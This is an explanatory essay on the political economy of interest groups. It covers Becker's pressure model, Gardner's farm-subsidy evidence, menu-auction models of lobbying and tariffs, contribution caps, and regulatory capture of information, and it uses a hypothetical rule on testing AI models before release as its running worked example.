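The economist Toke Aidt (2003), whom Hillman and Ursprung cite, added rent-seeking to Becker's model and found that Becker's reasoning holds only if every group is organized and active. Taxpayers have an incentive to stay passive, which in Aidt's analysis is strongest when the marginal deadweight cost is high. Wasteful policies can then win, contrary to Becker's claim.

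Lefebvre and Martimort, in *Reform for Sale*, also object that models in which competition among groups always produces an efficient policy cannot explain why some groups enter politics and others stay out. In their model, groups reward an official for a result but cannot observe how hard the official works for it. When two groups with opposing aims compete under these conditions, the weaker one may stay out.

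In Becker's model, each further dollar hurts the payers more as a transfer grows, so even a weak group should resist at some point, if only by voting. But this argument fails if the group's members don't know what the policy costs them.

Tullock thought politicians hide these costs deliberately. In his example, a city that wants to reward its bus drivers could raise their pay, but voters would notice. If it instead runs buses on routes few people use, it creates demand for drivers and appears to improve service. Taxpayers then pay for fuel and unneeded staff as well as for the drivers' gain. Giving all of that money to the drivers would be better for them and no worse for taxpayers, but voters would be more likely to object. In this account, competition for votes favors the wasteful method because it makes the transfer to the drivers harder to see.

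The economist Donald Wittman rejects the premise, arguing in *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995) and related work that voters are informed and that interest group spending does not distract them from choosing efficient policies. If he is right, a rival candidate could win votes by promising to cancel the empty buses. By contrast, *Investing in Influence*, a more recent paper, attributes systematic departures from majority preferences to persuasive lobbying.

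American sugar policy is hard to reconcile with Wittman's view. Gardner (1986), in *Farm Commodity Programs as Income Transfers*, reports that in the summer of 1985 sugar cost 21 cents a pound in New York and 3 cents on the world market. Import quotas kept the American price up and cost consumers about $3 billion a year. A tariff could have protected growers in the same way and returned part of that money to taxpayers. Instead, the government gave the quotas to exporting countries for free, and foreign exporters kept several hundred million dollars a year. Diplomacy may explain some of this decision, but that is a large sum for informed voters to overlook.

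### Farm programs as a test

Farm policy is a good place to test Becker's second proposition, because the deadweight cost of supporting a crop depends on the elasticity of supply and demand, or how strongly they respond to price. If supply has an elasticity of 2, a 1 percent rise in price raises output by 2 percent. In one of Bullock's examples, giving farmers an extra $60 through a subsidy wastes $20 when the elasticity is 2.0 and $38 when it is 3.2, because the subsidy pulls more land and labor away from better uses when supply is more elastic.

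Bruce Gardner, an agricultural economist at the University of Maryland, used these differences to explain why some farm products get more help than others. His 1986 article uses data on 17 American products from 1910 to 1980. Sugar, cotton and tobacco had been highly protected since 1933, beef cattle had received little protection, and hogs and eggs had never had much. He compared each product's protection with its elasticity, the number and location of its producers, and changes in farm income and prices.

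*Causes of U.S. Farm Commodity Programs* (Gardner 1987) finds that products with less elastic supply or demand received more protection, other things equal, as Becker's theory implies. Gardner gives sweet potatoes as an example of a crop that would be expensive to help. Sweet potatoes need little specialized land, so a subsidy would produce a large surplus and not much lasting gain for growers. Buyers can also switch easily to other foods, so limiting production would be wasteful. Gardner concludes that deadweight costs and the producers' costs of generating pressure both mattered.

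The evidence about pressure is less clear than that conclusion suggests. In 1986 Gardner listed the number of producers among the significant factors. But in *The Political Economy of U.S. Export Subsidies for Wheat* (Gardner 1996), he looked back on the 1987 study and saw no clear evidence that the number of producers or their geographic concentration made much difference. Imported products and those whose prices had recently fallen did better. Most of the variation between products remained unexplained.

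His figures for 1984–87 show why the effect of group size is hard to settle.

| Crop | Producers | Producers' annual gain | Gain as share of crop's market value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peanuts | 19,000 | $820 million | 76% |
| Rice | 12,000 | $460 million | 53% |
| Wheat | 352,000 | $3.25 billion | 48% |
| Sugar | 9,000 | $610 million | 36% |
| Corn | 627,000 | $4.2 billion | 25% |
| Cotton | 43,000 | $680 million | 19% |
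| Tobacco | 137,000 | $360 million | 16% |
| Soybeans | 442,000 | $410 million | 4% |

Three of the four most protected crops had fewer than 20,000 producers, as Olson would expect. Yet wheat had eight times as many producers as cotton and did far better. Wheat and soybean growers were similar in number, but wheat growers received twelve times the share.

Gardner's result on elasticity supports Becker, with an important limit. Growers of an inelastic crop gain more from each dollar spent on them, so they have more reason to lobby. That alone could explain why they receive more support, even if consumers and taxpayers never resisted. The study is therefore better evidence that deadweight cost discourages groups from seeking subsidies than that it makes those who pay for them resist.

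The history of milk price supports comes closer to showing that taxpayers resist. By the 1980s the government was repeatedly buying about 10 percent of American milk output to support the price. The government cut the support price from $13.10 to $11.60 per hundred pounds, and Gardner judged that the cost had become too high for the dairy farmers' influence to sustain. This is one case, and general concern about the budget could explain the cut as well as pressure from taxpayers could.

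Even if competing pressure limits waste, the programs that survive can still be expensive. Gardner estimated that farm programs in 1985 cost consumers and taxpayers $19 billion, while producers gained about $14 billion in the short run and about $9 billion in the long run. The long-run gain came to about $4,000 per farmer, at a cost of $190 to each worker outside farming.

Bullock's simulations show that the result can also depend on whether the subsidy is measured in total or per unit. When he raised the elasticity of supply from 0.85 to 1.62, the total subsidy fell from $49.98 to $39.20, as Becker's proposition implies, but the subsidy per unit rose from 59.3 to 61.4 cents. Because a less efficient subsidy can require a higher rate to deliver a smaller total, a researcher who looked only at the rate could mistake evidence for Becker's proposition for evidence against it. More elastic demand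 makes a production subsidy less wasteful, because consumers readily buy the extra output, but it makes a limit on production more wasteful.

### Taxes, regulation and the size of government

If waste makes taxpayers resist, a less wasteful tax should meet less resistance and let the government grow. Becker and Mulligan (2003) later tested this in *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government*, comparing a broad sample of countries from 1973 to 1990. Countries with broad taxes at fairly flat rates, which distort behavior less, had larger governments. The causation could run the other way, because a government that wants to spend more might adopt efficient taxes. To check, Becker and Mulligan examined oil shocks, wartime defense spending and grants between levels of government, and concluded that higher spending did not fully explain efficient taxes.

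Becker and Mulligan's chapter in Hall and Khoo applies the model to American regulation between 1890 and 1990. If groups can aim their pressure separately at taxes and at regulation, a more efficient tax should enlarge the budget and leave regulation unchanged. If the beneficiaries gain political power, both the budget and regulation should grow. Both grew over the century, though regulation grew more slowly, and programs for the elderly grew especially fast. Becker and Mulligan take this as a sign that the elderly gained influence, perhaps with help from more efficient taxes. But in the 1980s taxes rose while regulation declined by some measures, and they could not explain that decade with any single theory.

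They also acknowledge that their measures of regulation are crude and that other theories make mostly the same predictions. A government that redistributed income because it thought this was fair would also redistribute more when taxes became less wasteful. These trends fit Becker's model, but they cannot show that competition between interest groups caused them.

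## Menu auctions, in which groups bid for a policy

In a menu auction, the government has aims of its own, whereas in Becker's model it only turns pressure into policy. Groups pay the government to give up some of what it wants. Each group names a payment for every policy the government might choose, so economists call the bid a menu. The government then picks one policy and collects what each group offered for it.

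Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, worked out the theory. They had in mind contractors who bid on different parts and versions of a building project, and also officials who take bribes or hope for an industry job on retirement. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, applied the idea to tariffs, and after its publication in a journal in 1994 their paper became the leading model of trade lobbying. Their government wants money, perhaps for its next campaign, but also cares about its citizens. It maximizes

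*C* + *aW*,

where *C* is the total of the groups' payments, *W* is total welfare, and *a* is the weight on welfare. A government with *a* = 1 will accept a policy that does a dollar of harm in return for a dollar. A government with *a* = 10 wants ten dollars.

### Why economists single out truthful schedules

A menu auction can end in many ways, some of them wasteful. Bernheim and Whinston give the example of an object in two parts. Bidder A values the first part at 6, the second at 5 and the pair at 8. Bidder B values them at 5, 6 and 7. The best division gives the first part to A and the second to B, for a total value of 12. But suppose each bids 7 for the pair and nothing for either part. The seller gives the pair to A, who values it at only 8, and neither bidder can gain by changing only its own bids. Because the rival bids only for the pair, a bidder who wanted a single part would have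 to match that 7, and neither part is worth more than 6 to either bidder.

Bernheim and Whinston set such outcomes aside by concentrating on truthful schedules. A truthful schedule rises and falls with the policy exactly as the group's own benefit does, wherever the offer is above zero. If a group gets benefit *B*(*s*) from policy *s* and wants to keep *k* for itself, it offers

max[0, *B*(*s*) − *k*].

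The group chooses only one number, *k*. The schedule truthfully reflects how much the group prefers one policy to another, but the group still keeps part of its gain. In the two-part example, truthful bidding gives A the first part for 1 and B the second for 2.

There are good reasons to expect groups to bid truthfully. Whatever the other groups offer, at least one of a group's best replies is truthful, so the group loses nothing by bidding only in this way. Truthful outcomes also remain stable when bidders can talk privately. In the wasteful outcome above, A gains 1 and B gains nothing. If the two talked, they could switch to bids that leave A with 5 and B with 4, and neither would then want to back out. Bernheim and Whinston proved that truthful bidding produces exactly the payoffs that no such agreement can upset.

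Truthful bidding also leads the government to choose the policy that maximizes the joint payoff of itself and the organized groups. If a stricter rule costs the developers another $10 million, they offer $10 million less for it, so the government bears the loss as if it were its own. *Efficient Choice among Domestic and Trade Policies in the Grossman-Helpman Interest-Group Model* explains that no other policy could last because a group could offer the government a little more for the better policy, and the two could share the surplus. People outside the organized groups count only through *W*, so a dollar of benefit to them has weight *a*, compared with 1 + *a* for a dollar to a member of an organized group.

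In the simplest case, with two bidders and a decision-maker who cares only about money, each bidder pays what its presence costs the other. Without A, B would get both parts, worth 7 to it, instead of only the second, worth 6, so A pays 1. Without B, A would get a value of 8 instead of 6, so B pays 2. When the decision-maker also cares about the policy, each bidder's payment must also cover any loss its presence causes the decision-maker.

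### The testing rule as a menu auction

The invented testing rule illustrates this for a regulator with *a* = 1. As before, a unit is $10 million a year, the public gains 40*s* − 2*s*² and the developers pay 2*s*². If nobody lobbies, the regulator maximizes total benefit, 40*s* − 4*s*², and chooses *s* = 5, where the total is 100.

Now suppose that only the developers are organized. Their cost counts once in total benefit and again through their offers, so the regulator and the developers together maximize

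40*s* − 4*s*² − 2*s*² = 40*s* − 6*s*².

This is greatest where 40 − 12*s* = 0, or *s* = 3⅓, the cut used in the earlier examples. Total benefit there is 88.9, 11.1 less than the regulator could have had at *s* = 5. The developers must make up the difference by paying 11.1 units, or $111 million. They save $278 million in testing costs, for a net gain of $167 million.

Their whole schedule follows from that last figure, because a truthful offer gives the regulator everything above the $167 million they keep.

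| Strictness *s* | Total benefit | Developers' offer | Regulator's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | $333 million | $333 million |
| 2 | $640 million | $253 million | $893 million |
| 3⅓ | $889 million | $111 million | $1 billion |
| 4 | $960 million | $13 million | $973 million |
| 5 | $1 billion | $0 | $1 billion |

The regulator is indifferent between 3⅓ and 5, and one more dollar from the developers would tip the choice.

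If half the public also organizes, its members' gain of 20*s* − *s*² enters the sum as well:

40*s* − 6*s*² + 20*s* − *s*² = 60*s* − 7*s*².

The best policy is now *s* = 60/14, or 4.29. Without the developers, the regulator and the organized half would maximize 60*s* − 5*s*² by choosing *s* = 6, and would get 180. At 4.29 they get 165.3, so the developers pay the difference, 14.7 units, or $147 million. Without the organized half, the regulator and the developers would get 66.7 at *s* = 3⅓. At 4.29 they get 61.2, so the organized half pays 5.4 units, or $54 million. The stricter rule leaves the organized half $63 million better off after its payment. The unorganized half gains $118 million and pays nothing, which is Olson's free-riding problem again.

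With the entire public organized, the joint payoff is

40*s* − 6*s*² + 40*s* − 2*s*² = 80*s* − 8*s*²,

and *s* returns to 5. Without the developers, the regulator and the public would choose *s* = 6⅔ and get 266.7. At 5 they get 250, so the developers pay 16.7. Without the public, the regulator and the developers would get 66.7. At 5 they get 50, so the public also pays 16.7. Each side spends $167 million to arrive at the rule that the regulator would have chosen anyway.

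| Who lobbies | Strictness | Developers, after payment | Public, after payment | Regulator receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 5 | −$500 million | $1.5 billion | $0 |
| Developers only | 3⅓ | −$333 million | $1.11 billion | $111 million |
| Public only | 6⅔ | −$889 million | $1.67 billion | $111 million |
| Both | 5 | −$667 million | $1.33 billion | $333 million |

Both sides would be better off if neither lobbied, but whatever one side does, the other does better by lobbying. If the developers withdrew, they would save their $167 million but would face $389 million in extra testing costs.

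The regulator is the one who profits, and Bernheim and Whinston found that the decision-maker's receipts generally rise with the conflict between the bidders. An official who values these payments therefore has a reason to prolong a dispute. In the model, the payments are transfers from the groups to the official, so total benefit remains $1 billion, whereas the spending in Tullock's lottery is wasted.

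A group also gains influence if its favors are worth more to the official than they cost the group. A job after retirement may be such a favor. If each dollar the developers spent were worth two dollars to the regulator, their interests would count double in the bidding. Acting alone, they would lower strictness to 2.5 instead of 3⅓.

So far the developers have bid jointly. If the five bid separately and truthfully, the regulator still chooses 3⅓ and they still pay $111 million in total, but the theory does not determine how they divide it. One developer's share could be anywhere from about $3 million to about $46 million. Truthful bidding rules out the free-riding that, as Bernheim and Whinston remark, one might expect here. The model therefore assumes that Olson's problem does not arise for any group that takes part, and Grossman and Helpman take as given which groups do.

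### The tariff formula

Grossman and Helpman's economy is small, so it cannot affect world prices, and each industry depends on something only its owners have, such as specialized land or equipment. A tariff raises the domestic price and the owners' income. Consumers pay more, and the government shares the tariff revenue equally among the citizens. Some industries have a lobby and others do not. The tariff *t* on an industry's product is then

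*t*/(1 + *t*) = [(*I* − *α*)/(*a* + *α*)] × (*z*/*e*).

*I* is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 otherwise, *α* is the share of the population that belongs to some organized industry, *z* is the ratio of domestic output to imports, and *e* is the elasticity of import demand. An organized industry gets a higher tariff when it produces a lot relative to imports, because its owners gain on everything they sell while the tariff distorts only a small volume of trade. It gets a lower tariff when imports respond strongly to price, as Becker's proposition about deadweight cost implies.

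Suppose output equals imports, the elasticity is 2, half the population is organized and *a* = 1. An organized industry gets a tariff of 20 percent. An unorganized industry gets an import subsidy (a negative tariff) of about 14 percent, because members of the other lobbies are also consumers and bid for cheaper goods. If *a* were 50, the organized industry's tariff would be 0.5 percent. Free trade results if the government cares only about welfare. It also results if every industry has a lobby and every citizen belongs to one, just as strictness returned to 5 once both sides had organized.

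The formula assumes that the government has no better tool than a tariff. *Efficient Choice among Domestic and Trade Policies* shows that if the government can also subsidize production, it helps the lobbies only through subsidies and sets no tariffs, because a subsidy raises producers' income without raising prices for consumers. Real governments still use tariffs a great deal. Grossman and Helpman suggest that the lobbies themselves may prefer this more wasteful method. When a government can move money between groups at no cost, each group has to bid hard to stop the others from taking its share, and the government keeps most of the gains.

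### How much weight do governments give to welfare?

The formula lets researchers work backward from actual trade barriers to *a*. Goldberg and Maggi (1999) did this for American manufacturing in 1983. Their empirical study, *Protection for Sale*, takes its title from Grossman and Helpman's paper. They measured protection by the share of each industry's imports that faced barriers other than tariffs, such as quotas and antidumping duties, because governments negotiate tariffs with one another. They counted an industry as organized if its campaign contributions passed a threshold.

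The pattern broadly fit the model. As output rose relative to imports, protection fell in unorganized industries, as the formula implies, and rose in organized ones, though too weakly to rule out chance. Adding unemployment, industry concentration and other familiar explanations did not significantly improve the fit. Gawande and Bandyopadhyay (2000), in *Is Protection for Sale?*, also used data on American non-tariff barriers and tested the model's predictions about lobbying spending as well as protection. They concluded that the model deserved serious consideration.

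The estimates of *a*, the weight on welfare relative to contributions, were surprisingly high. Goldberg and Maggi estimated that welfare had about 98 percent of the weight in the government's objective and contributions about 2 percent. In their 1997 working paper, they put the weight on welfare at 50 to 88 times the weight on contributions, so an industry would have to pay at least $50 for every dollar of harm its protection caused. Taken literally, these estimates mean that contributions barely sway the government, but Goldberg and Maggi also rejected the hypothesis that it cared only about welfare.

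Goldberg and Maggi's explanation is that American trade was fairly open. Trade barriers covered only 13 percent of an industry's imports on average, and the model can explain so little protection only if lobbies have to pay a lot for it. Their other main estimate is harder to believe. It implies that 84 to 88 percent of the population belonged to an organized industry, which would make Olson's unorganized consumers and taxpayers a small minority, though the margin of error was wide.

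Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2009), in *What Governments Maximize and Why*, started from the opposite assumption, that every manufacturing industry has a lobby but the people those lobbies represent are a negligible share of the population. The formula then shrinks to

*t*/(1 + *t*) = (1/*a*) × (*z*/*e*).

They applied it to tariffs in 54 countries between 1988 and 2000. Estimates of *a* ran from 0.06 in Nepal and 0.16 in Bangladesh to 2.72 in India and above 10 in most rich countries. Only Hong Kong and Singapore, which had almost no tariffs, exceeded 50, though earlier studies had routinely found values that high for the United States, Australia and Turkey. The ranking of countries resembled that of a well-known index of perceived corruption. Governments put more weight on welfare where more of the population was informed, and less where advertising swayed voters more effectively, which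 made campaign money more useful.

These numbers look more sensible, but they are based on negotiated tariffs, which Goldberg and Maggi avoided using. Part of a rich country's high *a* may reflect what its trading partners demanded.

Bombardini (2008), in *Firm Heterogeneity and Lobby Participation*, changed the model by adding a fixed cost of contributing, so that only an industry's largest firms find it worthwhile. The share of output those firms produce replaces the yes-or-no variable *I* in the formula. Using contributions by individual firms, she obtained more plausible estimates and explained more of the variation in protection than the original model did. Industries with more unequal firms received more protection, as Olson's argument about large members would suggest. Xenia Matschke added the cost of raising revenue by means other than tariffs, which gives a government its own reason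 to favor tariffs. She found that the model fits American tariffs poorly without that cost.

An estimate of *a* may also reflect opposition that the model leaves out. Carmakers buy steel, so they have good reason to fight a steel tariff. If they keep the tariff low and the researcher's equation omits them, the researcher will mistake their influence for the government's concern for welfare.

A good fit is weak evidence for the protection-for-sale model. The trade economist Kala Krishna reports a simulation without bidding, in which organized industries received quotas when imports surged. The standard test, applied to these artificial data, still gave results consistent with the model. *Selling 'Protection for Sale'* also argues that the broader theory to which the model belongs conflicts sharply with how governments behave, despite the favorable statistics.

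### Why is there so little money?

The high estimates of *a* resemble Tullock's puzzle about how little interest groups spend. Dahm, Dur and Glazer (2012), in *How a firm can induce legislators to adopt a bad policy*, trace the puzzle to an article Tullock published in 1972. American campaign contributions then totaled about $200 million, while hundreds of billions of dollars were at stake in public spending and regulation. In 1998 political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign money for firms, unions and other groups, gave $220 million, 35 percent of it from corporate committees. Total spending on American elections in 2004 was about $4 billion. A few years later the government committed more than $500 billion to a single program to rescue firms in the financial crisis.

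The political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder gave the puzzle its usual name in *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). They reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and legislators' votes. Dahm and colleagues report that the estimated effect was statistically insignificant or ran in the wrong direction in roughly three-quarters of cases. Ansolabehere and his coauthors concluded that most contributions are a form of political participation by individuals who like taking part, and that contributions are only rarely an attempt to buy policy.

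In a menu auction, payments can be small for two opposite reasons. If only the developers are organized in the testing example, strictness is 10*a*/(2*a* + 1) and they pay 100*a*/(2*a* + 1)² units, which is small when *a* is either close to zero or very large.

| Weight on welfare *a* | Strictness | Developers save | Developers pay | Public loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | $500 million | $4.9 million | $1.48 billion |
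| 0.5 | 2.5 | $375 million | $125 million | $625 million |
| 1 | 3⅓ | $278 million | $111 million | $389 million |
| 10 | 4.76 | $46 million | $23 million | $49 million |
| 50 | 4.95 | $9.9 million | $4.9 million | $10 million |

The developers pay $4.9 million both when *a* is 50 and when *a* is 0.005. In the first case, influence is so expensive that they buy hardly any. In the second, they buy the near-abolition of the rule for almost nothing, because the regulator hardly minds and nobody else is bidding. The sum an industry pays is therefore a poor measure of its influence. The two sides paid the largest total in the example, $333 million, when both had organized, and the rule did not change.

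The low average level of US trade barriers favors the first explanation for tariffs. It is weaker evidence about obscure rules with no organized opposition, where the second explanation is most plausible.

Groups may also get results without paying. Ernesto Dal Bó (2007), discussed by Dahm and colleagues, considered a firm that promises to reward a legislator only for casting the deciding vote. If legislators expect a large majority to support the firm, no single vote will be decisive, so each legislator may as well join the majority, and the bill passes without the firm owing anything.

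Dahm and colleagues propose a related mechanism in which the firm offers an investment it wants to make anyway. They quote Lawrence O'Brien, a former adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, on how the National Football League dealt with Congress. The league had bills it wanted passed, and it put off deciding where to place new teams while a dozen or so states were hoping for one. Each legislator had a reason to appear friendly to the league, even if all their districts would have been better off without the bill. Records of campaign contributions would not show this kind of influence.

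### Promises, information and the rules of bidding

A menu auction works only if groups keep their promises to pay. Once the government has set the policy, a firm would gain by not paying, and courts do not enforce bribes. Dahm and colleagues make this objection and cite a study by McCarty and Rothenberg, who found that members of Congress did not punish groups that had failed to support them. Repeated dealings might solve the problem, because a firm that breaks its word will find it harder to make later deals. *Tacit Lobbying Agreements* (2010) tested this in the laboratory. One participant could transfer money to two competing candidates in the hope of lower taxes on herself. The money never bought policy when the players met only once, but it sometimes bought a substantial cut in redistribution when they met repeatedly. If the same is true outside the laboratory, the model suits established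 industries with permanent lobbyists better than it suits a campaign that forms around one rule.

The bidders also need a lot of information. The developers must know exactly how much the regulator values each step of strictness to offer $111 million and no more, and they must know the public's stake to bid against the public. Bernheim and Whinston thought full information was a fair approximation for contractors, who know one another's costs, but few people could estimate what 100 million citizens would pay for safer AI models.

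The result also depends on the form of the bids. Boylan (1996), in *An optimal auction perspective on lobbying*, describes two lobbies, each of which gains 3 from its own favored policy and loses 100 from the other's. A third policy harms neither. In a menu auction, the official picks the third policy and collects 3 from each lobby. But if each lobby can back only one policy, and the highest bidder wins and pays, each will bid up to 103 to avoid the other's choice. The official then adopts one of the two harmful policies and collects 103.

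In laboratory experiments, people seem to bid more like Boylan's second pair. Kirchsteiger and Prat (1999), in *Common Agency and Computational Complexity*, pointed out that a truthful schedule is hard to compute because it needs a sensible price for every policy, including those nobody expects. They proposed a simpler "natural" equilibrium, in which each group offers money for at most one policy. This can leave both groups worse off. Suppose a regulator who cares only about money can set strictness at 0, 5 or 10. The developers offer $2 billion for 0 and the public offers $2 billion for 10. Neither side can gain by bidding for 5 instead, because it would have to match the other's $2 billion by itself. With truthful schedules, the regulator would choose 5, and each side would pay $500 million and be better off.

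Kirchsteiger and Prat ran an experiment on a game in which the two theories predict different policies. Participants reached the natural outcome in 65 percent of matches and the truthful outcome in less than 5 percent. *Inefficient equilibria in lobbying* (2001) develops the argument further. Professional lobbyists have more time and practice than laboratory subjects. They can also talk to their opponents, and Bernheim and Whinston's case for truthful bidding is strongest when bidders can do so. Still, the result seriously weakens the claim that competing bids lead to a policy that maximizes the joint payoff, since a compromise may attract no money if each group bids only for its favorite.

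### Limited budgets and contribution caps

The basic model also assumes that every group can pay as much as the policy is worth to it. Ko's *Menu auctions with non-transferable utilities and budget constraints* shows that truthful outcomes remain stable against private agreements when budgets are limited. But these outcomes may not be good for society, because a poor group cannot bid as much as a policy is worth to it.

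*Campaign Finance Regulation with Competing Interest Groups* (Ujhelyi, 2008) examines whether a legal cap on contributions helps, using a menu auction in which lobbies have limited budgets. In the model, two lobbies want opposite extremes, and the middle policy is best for society. The politician considers social welfare only to break ties. If one lobby has less money than its rival and too little to pay for the middle policy, the rival gets its favorite policy.

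In the earlier example, where strictness can be 0, 5 or 10, suppose the public's organization has $20 million and the developers have far more. The developers win by offering slightly over $20 million for no testing. If each side's contributions are capped at $10 million, neither can outbid the other, and the politician chooses 5 out of a slight concern for welfare. Total benefit rises from zero to $1 billion. Ujhelyi proved that, as long as organizing is free, any equal cap low enough to bind both lobbies produces the best policy. Such a cap helps the poorer lobby, hurts the richer one and reduces the total the politician can extract from them.

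Organizing usually costs money, and that cost can make a cap harmful. A group that expects to be outbid doesn't organize. A cap gives it a chance, so it may spend money on staff and lobbyists to enter. Suppose a compromise would be worth $60 million to a group but only $20 million to society, because the other side loses $40 million. If organizing costs $30 million, the group will enter under a cap, and society ends up $10 million worse off. In other cases, one lobby enters and its rival drops out, so policy swings from one extreme to the other. Whether a cap is worthwhile depends largely on why the weaker side was absent. If it had the support to organize but too little money to compete, and much is at stake, a cap can do a lot of good.

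Ujhelyi found that without budget limits, the incentive to enter is much closer to the socially optimal one. A group that enters against an organized rival pays an amount equal to the loss its presence causes that rival. Its own gain therefore equals the gain in total benefit, and it enters only if this gain exceeds the cost of organizing.

The model also explains why contributions usually fall below the legal limit. Groups make their highest offers for policies they like better than the one they get, but outsiders see only the payment for the policy the government chose. When both sides organize in the testing example with *a* = 1, the public pays $167 million for strictness 5 but offers $444 million for strictness 6⅔.

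Some American figures are consistent with the idea that caps favor weaker groups. Missouri introduced limits on contributions by corporations and unions for its 2002 elections. Business contributions fell from $6.7 million in 2000 to $2.2 million, while labor contributions fell only from $1.5 million to $1.3 million, so labor's total rose from 23 to 58 percent of business's. In 2004 environmental groups gave $17,000 to legislative candidates in Illinois, which had no limits, and the energy industry gave $2.3 million. In neighboring Michigan, which had limits, environmental groups gave $34,000 and the energy industry gave $647,000. Ujhelyi calls the interpretation of such examples speculative. The comparisons do not account for other differences between the elections and the states, or show whether policy improved.

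## When groups pay a regulator to hide what it knows

In a menu auction everybody knows the facts, and groups bid over the decision. But a legislature often relies on an agency to find out a firm's costs or whether its product is safe, and a group may pay the agency to hide what it finds. Estache and Wren-Lewis (2010), in *What Anti-Corruption Policy Can Learn from Theories of Sector Regulation*, distinguish the capture of decisions, which Stigler, Becker and the menu auction models describe, from the capture of information. When a group captures information, even a legislature that cares only about the public can adopt a bad rule.

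The standard model of captured information comes from Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal version 1991). In the model, a legislature sets policy, an agency investigates, and a firm knows its own costs. The agency sometimes finds proof of those costs and sometimes finds nothing. It can hide proof by claiming that its search failed, but it cannot invent proof.

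First, the firm learns its costs, and the agency and the interest groups learn the result of the investigation. The legislature, which knows neither, then announces how the agency's pay and the firm's treatment will depend on the agency's report. Next, any group may offer the agency a side deal. Finally, the agency reports, the firm produces, and the legislature pays them both. Because the legislature moves before the groups do, it can promise a reward for evidence that is large enough to make a side deal unprofitable.

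A side deal costs a group more than the agency receives. Bribes carry a risk of punishment, an official would rather have cash than an expensive dinner, and the group's members have to organize to raise the money. Let *G* be the group's gain from silence, *c* the extra cost of delivering a dollar's worth of favors, and *R* the agency's reward for reporting. The group cannot profitably buy silence if

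(1 + *c*)*R* ≥ *G*.

### The price of an honest report

Suppose an agency tests an AI model before release. If the agency proves that the model failed, the rule blocks the release. If it proves that the model passed, the developer may release it without restrictions. If the agency reports nothing, the developer may release the model with restrictions. Half of any side payment is lost before it reaches the agency, so *c* = 1. The units of money are arbitrary because only the proportions matter.

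When the agency has proof of a failure, reporting it leaves the developer 30 units worse off than a restricted release would. The developer would pay up to 30 for silence, but only 15 would reach the agency, so a reward of 15 makes reporting at least as attractive as silence. When the agency has proof of a pass, the developer wants it reported, but an advocacy group that favors the restrictions would lose 4 units from the report and could get at most 2 to the agency.

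| What the agency finds | Who gains from silence | Gain from silence | Reward needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of failure | Developer | 30 | 15 |
| Proof of a pass | Advocacy group | 4 | 2 |
| Nothing | Nobody | 0 | 0 |

If the agency proves a failure in 20 percent of tests and a pass in 50 percent, the rewards average 4 units a test, of which 3 are due to the developer. Laffont and Tirole count the reward as a gain to the agency, so society loses only what it wastes in raising the money through taxes. They put that waste at about 30 cents per dollar in the United States, which comes to 1.2 units a test in this example.

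Once the rewards are in place, nobody pays a bribe, but the threat of bribery still shapes policy because the legislature has to pay to prevent it. Laffont and Tirole suspect that observable bribery is a small part of the problem, and that the larger part consists of rules that exist only to prevent bribery.

The developer and the advocates want to suppress different findings, so the legislature has to pay the regulator to report both kinds honestly. It therefore has to pay more when the advocates organize. In Tullock's lottery, by contrast, the two groups offset each other, because each dollar the public spends lowers the developers' chance of winning.

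### Which facts a group wants hidden

Size and organization still matter in this model because they affect how much of a group's money reaches the agency. If a diffuse group of millions lost 99 percent of what it raised, its stake of 200 units would require a reward of only 2, the same reward that the advocacy group's stake of 4 requires.

If those millions of people instead want failures reported, they have no influence on the reward, however large their stake, because the agency already reports failures and has nothing to sell them. Laffont and Tirole argue that the agency cannot credibly threaten to hide a failure unless they pay, because it would lose its reward by staying silent. They allow an exception for an agency that can build a reputation for carrying out such threats.

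Their own example is a regulated monopoly. Congress covers the firm's costs and pays it a fee for the effort of reducing them. Some firms have low costs for reasons outside their control, such as a newer plant, and can pose as high-cost firms while putting in less effort. Suppose *e* units of effort cost the managers *e*²/2, and a newer plant lowers the firm's costs by the same amount as 2 units of effort. If Congress wants 6 units of effort from a high-cost firm, it must pay a fee of 18. A low-cost firm can reach the same costs with 4 units of effort, which cost it 8, so it gains 10 from the fee.

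An uninformed Congress can reduce this profit by asking high-cost firms for less effort. If it asks for 4 units, the fee is 8 and a low-cost firm posing as a high-cost one keeps only 6. But high-cost firms then put less effort into cutting costs, so their prices rise and their output falls.

The firm therefore wants the agency to hide proof that its costs are low. Neighbors who breathe the plant's smoke want the agency to hide proof that its costs are high, because if Congress knew, it would demand more effort from the firm and get more output, which means more smoke. The firm's customers want more output, so they want the agency to report everything. Laffont and Tirole prove that the customers have no power in this model even if they can organize.

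The 1991 version of *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* draws the general conclusion that a group has more power when it favors inefficient regulation. The paper measures inefficiency by how much more the industry knows than Congress does.

The same people can gain or lose this power when the issue changes. If the plant's output is fixed and the question is how much cleaner equipment to install, the neighbors want more of it. Congress would order more if it were informed, so the neighbors now want it to learn the truth, which leaves them without power. Laffont and Tirole apply the same reasoning to welfare benefits. The poor want an efficient program because it can pay generous benefits, while the rich save on taxes when the program is inefficient and has to stay small.

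This doesn't necessarily contradict Becker's argument that waste weakens a group, because Becker asked how hard groups will push when a policy's costs are known, while Laffont and Tirole asked whose wishes an agency can grant by staying silent. They also use "power" in an unusual sense, to mean that a group's ability to organize makes Congress change its policy, even if the change hurts the group.

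### When better organization backfires

Suppose the developer in the testing case finds a more efficient way to deliver favors, so that only a quarter of their value is lost. With a stake of 30, it can now offer the agency favors worth up to 22.5, and the reward needed to counter them rises from 15 to 22.5. The legislature can pay the higher reward, or it can make the agency's silence less valuable to the developer by tightening the restrictions that apply when the agency reports nothing.

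If the developer's gain from hiding a failure drops from 30 units to 20 because of the tighter restrictions, the necessary reward falls back to 15. The developer is now 10 units worse off whenever the agency really has found nothing, and it gets nothing in return because the reward still prevents any side deal. In the same way, the monopoly earns less profit as it gets better at delivering favors.

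Organizing the advocates can help the developer. If the legislature tightens the restrictions that follow silence, the advocates gain more when the agency hides a pass, perhaps 8 instead of 4. The legislature can ignore this if the advocates have no way to pay the agency. Once they are organized and can pay, the legislature must raise the agency's reward for reporting a pass from 2 to 4, which is a reason to tighten the restrictions less.

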